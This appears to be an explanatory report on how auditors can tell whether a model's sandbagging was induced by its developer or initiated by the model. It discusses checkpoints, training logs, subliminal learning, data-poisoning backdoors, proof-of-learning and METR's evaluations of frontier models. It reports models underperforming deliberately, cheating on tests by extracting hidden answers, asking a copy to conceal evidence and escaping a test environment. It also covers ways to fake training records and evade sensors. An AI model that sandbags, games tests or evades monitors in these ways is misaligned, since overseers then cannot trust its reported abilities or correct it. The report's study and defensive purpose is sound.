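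Log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens, give a much stronger signal than text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) could detect a single step of fine-tuning by requesting one token at a time, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. But providers can withhold these numbers. Cai and colleagues noted that in March 2025 OpenAI supplied them for the 20 likeliest tokens and Anthropic for none. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also needs only the first token of each answer, and is meant for users with only black-box access. Both methods compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so an evaluator who recorded outputs during an audit could check for changes after release without a copy of the weights.

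A substituted model is stronger evidence of who caused the sandbagging than a probe score or a response to noise, because a model ordinarily does not choose which weights a server loads. If the evaluator received a weaker model than the public did, someone at the developer or the hosting company was responsible. The difference might be due to an innocent mix-up or a late improvement to the public model, so the evaluator would still need evidence of intent. If the versions match, a lock in the weights and a choice by the model remain equally possible.

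### Why earlier checkpoints matter more than the final weights

No test on the final weights can separate two histories that would have produced them. Earlier checkpoints can, because histories that end in the same weights need not pass through the same ones on the way. With $C$ for an earlier checkpoint, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the two histories, it is quite possible that

$$P(C \mid W_{\text{final}}, H_1) \neq P(C \mid W_{\text{final}}, H_2).$$

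A series of checkpoints can also show when the score fell. Suppose the developer saved 65, and the earliest does well on the test while the last does badly. The auditor tests the middle one, keeps the half of the series in which the fall occurred, and repeats. If the score fell only once, six tests narrow the fall to two neighbouring checkpoints. The auditor can then compare the activations of those two without months of unrelated training obscuring the differences.

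Earlier checkpoints also help with the weaknesses of the other methods. When fine-tuning raises a suspiciously low score, a high score from an earlier checkpoint is good evidence that the model had the skill before the auditor's fine-tuning. If adding noise improves the final model but never the earlier checkpoint, ordinary under-elicitation is a less likely explanation. The auditor can also fine-tune an earlier checkpoint on harmless material to make the matched controls that probes need, although Soopal and colleagues' results suggest that even these controls may not be enough.

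Comparing checkpoints reveals less if the model began holding back before the skill appeared in its scores. Every checkpoint would then score low, as it would if the developer had left the subject out of training. The developer also chooses which checkpoints to hand over, and could leave out the revealing ones or supply one from a different training run. An outsider could detect a later swap if the developer had given them fingerprints of the checkpoints during training.

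Even a sudden, narrow drop in scores does not prove that the developer chose the strategy. WordMill's Mill-3 began to underperform after fine-tuning on documents that made low scores look profitable, and its checkpoints could show a drop as abrupt as training on wrong answers would cause. An auditor could use the checkpoints to find when in training the drop occurred, but would need the training data from that period to determine whether the model was trained on wrong answers or only on documents that gave it a reason to answer wrongly.

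## What training data and training records show

For the period in which a score fell, an auditor would want the training data, the settings of each training job, and whatever staff wrote about them.

### What each kind leaves in a company's files

A developer that trains a model to fail, as WordMill did with Mill-1, needs a dataset of wrong answers, or of refusals on selected subjects. An engineer has to write a training configuration, the file that names the dataset, the starting checkpoint and settings such as the learning rate. The computing cluster logs the job. The company will probably test the model before and after to see whether the training worked. Somebody senior probably approved the plan in a message or a meeting.

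An auditor who asks only for training data would miss sandbagging done by other methods, which leave different records. A hidden system prompt or a filter on the evaluator's account should appear in the change history of the serving software. If the company substituted a weaker model, its deployment logs should show that the evaluator and the customers received different checkpoints.

If the model initiated the sandbagging, the records would contain no plan for it, but they might still show the conditions that led to it. Suppose a developer's reinforcement learning penalises hazardous answers, and the grader counts a confused answer about virology as safe. The model then gets more reward for a wrong answer than for a correct one, although the developer only wanted it to refuse. The training data might also include documents like Mill-3's, which describe thresholds and the consequences of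 exceeding them. Exploration hacking could show up as a training curve that stays flat on a few skills while similar skills improve.

| Record | Developer-induced | Model-initiated | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or selective refusals in the data | Expected if the method was fine-tuning | Not expected | Research on sandbagging, or answers scraped from weaker models |
| Short training job just before the evaluation | Expected if the method was fine-tuning | Not expected | Late repair of a fault |
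| High internal score, low official score | Likely | Possible if the model recognised only the official test | Different prompts or tools |
| Messages about keeping the score down | Likely, unless staff avoided writing | Not expected | Jokes, or planning for an honest experiment |
| Rewards that favour failure | Possible, as a disguise | Possible cause | Faulty grader |
| Documents about thresholds | Possible, as a disguise | Possible cause | Ordinary web text |
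| Flat curve on a few skills | Possible | Expected with exploration hacking | Tasks that are too hard |

A company's internal messages are hard for outsiders to get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Their access could include training environments, logs, messaging channels and interviews with staff.

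### Which absences are informative

A missing record counts against an explanation only if the record would probably exist were the explanation true and, as the Bayesian example showed, nobody could have removed it. Automatic records are the most useful here. A cluster's scheduler normally logs every job, and the billing and storage systems keep traces of it too, so anyone hiding a job would have to alter several systems consistently. Suppose the score fell between two checkpoints, and complete logs list only one job in that period, a broad round of chat training whose data contain no wrong answers about the tested subject. Deliberate training on wrong answers is then a much less likely explanation for the drop.

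A gap in a regular series of tests can be evidence against the developer. If a developer tested every checkpoint for biology skills except the last three before the official evaluation, it should be able to explain why it skipped them.

The absence of a written plan is only weak evidence against developer-induced sandbagging, because people can agree on a plan without writing it down or can destroy the records, as Volkswagen's employees did when they deleted thousands of documents. It would also be hard to show that a frontier model's training data contains no documents about thresholds, because ordinary web text includes safety policies, news reports and papers about sandbagging. For the same reason, finding a few such documents barely changes the odds that a model is sandbagging. Steady improvement on every skill during training is evidence against exploration hacking, but a model could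 have learned a skill normally and started hiding it later.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data probably helped the successful teams in the hidden-objective audit game, but an auditor could read an entire dataset and still miss the cause of a low score. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

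Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 continuations that contained only numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on them without any mention of the animal. When the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, the share of a Qwen student's answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% if the student was trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt. The share reached 97.9% when the system prompt in both training and testing called the student ChatGPT.

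The signal seems to lie in small differences in which numbers the teacher prefers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers with different favourite animals write nearly identical lists of numbers if they always choose the most likely next token. The lists differ only at scattered positions, and leaving those tokens out of the student's training largely stops the effect.

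Subliminal learning can be fragile. In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training.

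Later experiments have transferred skills and conditional behaviors as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French and none of those with male names.

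A lock that makes a model fail when it sees a certain signal is also a conditional rule, so it might pass to a student in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this, and their students never matched their teachers. In the French experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens and from the positions in the text where they occurred, so an archive that kept only the text would lack part of what the student learned from.

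A teacher model can sometimes pass a hidden preference to a student built on a different base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, give short answers to ordinary instructions. They then removed every answer that visibly showed the preference. The preference still passed from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, and the method also worked for a preference triggered by a password. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped the transfer, including having another model rewrite every answer and using a judge model that knew exactly how the attack worked.

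Subliminal learning could make the origin of sandbagging harder to establish, because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. If Mill-2 had written part of its successor's training data, the successor might sandbag too, even if the data contained no suspicious examples and no one at WordMill knew the cause. WordMill could also deliberately use a locked teacher to produce data that looked just as harmless. An auditor therefore needs to know which model wrote the data and what instructions it had, as well as what the data contain.

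Software can sometimes identify the training examples responsible for a trait. Weckbecker and colleagues tested methods that estimate how much each example pushed a model towards a particular answer. The highest-ranked 30% of examples had as much effect on one Qwen model's preference for dogs as the whole dataset. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and on another model, OLMo, rankings of whole examples were mostly no better than chance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the training data. This might help an auditor who has checkpoints from before and after training.

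### How few documents can plant a behaviour

An explicit cause can also be too small to notice. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during a model's main training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

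Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

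Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this for a more complex behaviour, in which a model runs an attacker's command when it meets certain folder names. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through ordinary training on clean data. After the clean training, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. It still did so occasionally when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned, or about 500,000 in total.

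General ability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the main training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The success of poisoning can depend on the poisoned examples' share of the data rather than their number, as it did in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary prose stating the rule usually worked better than sample conversations in which a model followed it. This gives some support to the story of Mill-3, whose behaviour came from documents instead of examples. But Mill-3 had to infer a strategy from facts about costs and thresholds, while Hu and colleagues' documents stated what to do. An auditor should therefore search for text about how models behave on tests, as well as for wrong answers.

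An auditor reading documents at random would probably miss such text. If 250 documents in a training set of 10 billion contain it, an auditor who reads a million at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. A keyword search could do much better if the auditor knew what to look for. The documents' source also matters, because anyone could have planted text on a public website, while a folder of the same documents made by an employee would point to someone inside the company.

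### Checking a training history

An auditor also has to know that the records are genuine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the information evaluators receive about models is limited and often impossible to verify.

A verifier can check a training history by repeating part of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this method as a way for a company to prove it had done the work of training a model. cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) explains that the verifier starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the next training step with the declared data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware noise causes slight differences between the two, so the verifier sets a small tolerance.

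Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted this to the question of what data a model trained on. In their proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can retrain any segment between checkpoints $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$. If this gives $\hat W_i$, the error is

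$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}.$$

The error is the distance between the two results, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. It should be small if the transcript is accurate.

Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than similar examples it has not seen. For an example $d$, with $\mathcal L$ for the model's error and $D_v$ for a set of examples held out of training, this temporary memorisation is

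$$M(d,W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'\in D_v}[\mathcal{L}(d',W)] - \mathcal{L}(d,W).$$

The model's memorization of a training example $d$ should jump at the first checkpoint after it trains on $d$. Testing 1% of the data in every segment and checking the data's order takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The order comes from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset, so changing one example would change the order of everything. This makes it hard to construct a false dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

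In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, researchers secretly added data to one of 18 training segments, either 5% from a different source or 50% from the same source. The memorisation test missed both additions because a verifier cannot test examples it does not know about. But the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining the segment exposed the difference.

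The protocol has gaps that matter for sandbagging. Choi and colleagues say it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and backdoors planted with little data or small changes to the weights. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training, so nobody knows them in advance.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a short, concentrated change. If a fraction $q$ of the segments is false, retraining $s$ randomly chosen segments has a probability of about $1-(1-q)^s$ of finding at least one false segment. Ten checks have an 89% chance of finding one if a fifth of the segments are false, but only a 1% chance if one in a thousand is.

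Researchers have also found several ways to fake a training history. A developer can start the history from weights already close to the final ones, join two unrelated runs, invent checkpoints between two real ones, or construct data that push the weights in a chosen direction. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented attacks that need a fraction of the computation of earlier ones. It concluded that a provably robust proof-of-learning scheme requires a better understanding of how neural networks learn. Choi and colleagues' protocol counters the attacks published before it, but they do not claim that it is provably secure.

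An honest developer accused of sandbagging has the harder task of proving that it did not train on wrong answers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a model was not trained on a given dataset as a direction for future research.

### How small the training run would be

Compute accounting is meant to detect undeclared training by tracking what a company's chips do. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and require the company to explain each fingerprint with a training transcript. The scheme is for very large runs, and Shavit says it does not cover small ones or the fine-tuning of existing models.

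A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with a trillion parameters on 500 wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times:

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (500 \times 1{,}000 \times 3) = 9 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}.$$

Shavit projects that the main training of a model this size would take $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 1.47 million days on one Nvidia H100 chip at full speed. The fine-tuning run is about 14 million times smaller. At 40% of full speed, it would take about six hours on one chip, or a minute and a half on 256 chips, not counting the time to load the model.

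A company with 100,000 such chips could not find this run in its daily total unless the total was accurate to about 0.0003%. Random fingerprints would probably miss it too. If each chip saved one every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, the chance that any would be saved during the run would be only about 2.6%, and inspectors might never examine the chip that saved it. A log of individual jobs could show the run easily if it included jobs as short as a minute and recorded which checkpoint each job started from and which it produced.

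Electrical measurements don't rely on the company's own logs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter on a whole data centre. Large training runs make power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. When the operator did not try to hide them, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. But the simulation treated small fine-tuning jobs as background activity rather than as runs to detect, so the method would not reveal a brief fine-tuning run on wrong answers.

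A sensor on each chip can detect much shorter runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current one chip drew while idle or answering prompts, then looked for anything different. The method detected all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes.

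The operator could defeat this method by secretly training while the verifier recorded the chip's normal behaviour. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold hid one kind of training completely and caused no alarms on permitted work. A sensor is also less useful on chips that a developer openly uses for training, since the current does not show whether the answers in the dataset are right or wrong.

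*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines sensors with partial re-running of declared work, validation of data and code, and whistleblower programmes. A whistleblower might be able to explain why someone ran a job, which sensors cannot detect.

### Tracing one model's history

An auditor investigating one model can examine just the training between its first checkpoint and its last, rather than all of the company's computing, because any training that affected the submitted weights happened in that span. If the developer gave the auditor fingerprints of the checkpoints as it made them, and each logged job names its starting and finishing checkpoints, a missing job would leave a gap in the sequence. The developer could hide the gap by logging the job with a false dataset, but retraining on that dataset should give different weights from those in the finishing checkpoint.

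Fine-tuning runs are small enough that the auditor could repeat all of the fine-tuning on fixed examples instead of sampling it. Repeating 1,000 runs like the one above would take about 0.007% of the computing used in the main training. Hardware noise might still hide very small changes, and repeating the runs would not solve the problem of checking reinforcement learning.

If every job reproduces and the score falls during one of them, the auditor can repeat that job with parts of its data removed. For example, if Mill-3's score no longer falls when the auditor leaves out the documents about thresholds and costs, those documents probably caused the drop, though this would not prove what WordMill intended. The test could work even for subliminal learning, where no single example looks suspicious, because the auditor can remove whole sources of data at a time.

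## What outside evaluators of frontier models were shown

Outside evaluators of frontier models have usually been shown much less than a complete training history. In August 2025, METR finished a three-week evaluation of GPT-5's reasoning version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company answered METR's requests for background information and showed it the model's reasoning in some tests. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its capabilities.

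### Reading the model's reasoning and asking its developer

This conclusion rested partly on GPT-5's reasoning. Another model, o4-mini, reviewed 789 test runs for METR and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves and saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the exact task. METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures and thought that a sufficiently capable model could sandbag on its tests, but it judged that GPT-5 probably couldn't do so without being caught.

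The rest came from an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR could not test and asked OpenAI to confirm. OpenAI answered that the relevant capabilities "were not artificially suppressed in the model" and that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and of no prompting method or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

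Reading the model's reasoning provided evidence about the model, but the checklist was an assurance from OpenAI. A lock like the one in Cedar makes a model fail without any plan appearing in its chain of thought, so 789 clean runs are little evidence of whether a developer suppressed a skill. METR had only OpenAI's assurance on that question. Even the evidence about the model depended partly on OpenAI, because clean reasoning means less if the developer has trained the model not to write down its plans. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) similarly describes the checklist as raising METR's confidence that its measurements and monitoring were not misleading.

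Sato, who worked on METR's report, said that the published version left out the checklist's exact wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions.

In November 2025, METR evaluated a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and said it was assuming OpenAI's assurances were true and had not verified them. METR had less evidence from the model this time. It had visible reasoning for 81 transcripts, but only 31 came from a test of ability, in AI research, and the others came from scenarios about misbehaviour. A monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier check, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it did equally well here and the 31 runs were independent, finding no real cases among them rules out only sandbagging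 rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence.

METR also checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a surprisingly low time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, which fitted the long-run trend, and OpenAI said that it matched expectations based on the computing power used in training. This check is useful because the trend comes mostly from earlier models, whose results the new model cannot influence. But the result fitted both a trend in which time horizons double every seven months and one in which they double every four, so a moderate loss of ability could go unnoticed. A developer who knew the trend could also aim for a score that fits it.

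OpenAI told METR on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later. An evaluator who reaches a model only through an API (a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers) would have trouble finding such a bug or a deliberate change on their own.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the staff were checking for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

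### Checking the developer's answers

METR went further in checking a developer's claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold.

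METR published the checklist it sent to Anthropic, but could not publish the answers. Two of the items closely match the two kinds of sandbagging. The first is that Anthropic had not trained or modified the model to silently reduce a capability covered by its autonomy and AI research thresholds, or in a way that would predictably do so. The word "predictably" would cover a developer who did not aim for a low score but could have foreseen one. The second is that nobody had observed the model playing dumb, or reasoning about how to do badly in evaluations, at any point in training. This item covers earlier checkpoints and requires monitoring that should have detected the behaviour. An outside evaluator with API access to the finished model could not check either answer.

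METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so it could look for discrepancies. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR managed to interview only one employee before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers.

One interview is a small sample, but a developer's assurance can be more informative when other people can see it and contradict it. To take invented figures, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer has suppressed a skill, and that an innocent developer would deny it 99% of the time. If a guilty developer would deny it 90% of the time, a denial lowers the evaluator's estimate only to 4.6%. If a guilty developer would deny it only 30% of the time, for fear that an employee will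 speak up, a denial lowers the estimate to 1.6%.

An assurance can also be wrong without anyone lying. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, an assumption that evidence from the model's reasoning depends on. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR might not have asked that follow-up question with a shorter list or less time.

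METR and Anthropic also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that sandbagging would be difficult for Opus 4 because it had trained the model hard for reliable performance. METR replied that Anthropic had not described the training, which might have concentrated on short tasks and left the model able to sandbag on long ones. Anthropic also argued that a model would gain little by looking weak, since people would use it less and give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR thought that a misaligned model might have reasons to look weak, such as misleading researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from these models was low.

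Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement before publication and changed nothing. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic had made to its own report. METR found the cuts justified and correctly marked. The cut material covered, among other things, how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, which an investigator of developer-induced sandbagging would particularly want to see.

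### Internal models from four companies

After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR pointed out that testing a model just before release comes too late for risks from internal use, because a company can use the model internally for months before then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how the company used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

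Testing internal models makes one form of developer-induced sandbagging harder, because a company cannot have METR test only a weakened version prepared for release. But METR still needed the companies to tell it which internal model was the most capable.

None of the four companies could veto the whole report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. This right also makes the published findings a selected sample, because a company with something to hide would be the most likely to use it.

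METR acknowledged that it depended on the companies' goodwill. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This could seriously limit an investigation into sandbagging, because an early suspicion of a developer is likely to be both unflattering and hard to defend.

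### When tests stop giving a usable score

By June 2026, METR was struggling to measure models' ability at all. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also shared the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. The railfree version helps reveal ability that safeguards would otherwise hide. But METR accessed both versions through an API, so it could not inspect their weights.

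The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
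| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Unlike sandbagging, cheating usually raises a score. But if an evaluator marks the cheated tasks as failures, the result may understate what the model could have done honestly, by an unknown amount. Deliberate underperformance would be hard to notice in estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

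METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied more on OpenAI for evidence of what the model could do.

OpenAI told METR about incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who tests only before release cannot tell better behaviour from better concealment, and METR thought that telling them apart required deep access to the developer's internal systems. The publication terms were the same as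 in November 2025.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its argument that sabotage is unlikely on experience with earlier models, training incentives and an alignment assessment that found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The company's autonomy tests had mostly become too easy to assess the separate risk that models might automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers.

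A survey of a developer's employees about their work with a model is useful evidence about model-initiated sandbagging. To mislead them, the model would have to underperform during months of ordinary work with people who wanted it to succeed, not just on tasks that look like tests. The survey is weak evidence against developer-induced sandbagging, because the respondents work for the developer and the developer chooses whom to ask.

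In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed widespread sandbagging on safety work as one of eight ways a model could create the conditions for a catastrophe. The definition of sandbagging used here excludes such poor work on the job. METR thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that evaluators do not have when they test a model before its release.

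### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues trace the practice of embedding evaluators in a company to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Someone investigating sandbagging under the same limits could not have fine-tuned the suspect model or repeated the test on which it scored low.

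Besides employee-like access, Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. They also recommend that the developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and that the evaluator say whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

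Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers can publish without permission but see less, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

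The exception for legal privilege could matter in a case of developer-induced sandbagging. If employees discussed how to stay below a regulatory threshold, they might well have done so with the company's lawyers, and METR might not be able to see those messages.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The assessments differ considerably in scope, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each one needs.

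| Evaluator and host | Training data and earlier checkpoints | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's, which Anthropic says should extend to how it trained its models | Redactions in narrow, agreed categories; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Relevant training data, records of training changes, and intermediate checkpoints | Redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
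| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts from earlier training runs | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

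OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, and by the time a correction appears, few people may still be using the model it concerns.

### Testing an assurance instead of accepting it

Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to providing the evidence that earlier evaluators lacked. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether training rewarded the model for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR had to accept OpenAI's word on closely related points. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to see the code and datasets, the results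 of reinforcement learning with the available reasoning and rewards, and the answers of intermediate checkpoints. It could use these to look for a reward that favours wrong answers, or to find out when a model started to hold back.

Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If a score fell during a training stage outside the agreed period, Apollo might not see the drop.

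METR's first assignment at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed, but for the one training run it covers, METR can sample the model's attempts as well as the checkpoints. Those attempts are a large part of the training data in reinforcement learning, and exploration hacking would show up in them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests of alignment, with access to several models and their raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, but it will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would therefore learn of any sandbagging Transluce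 found in an unreleased model, even though Transluce could not publish that finding.

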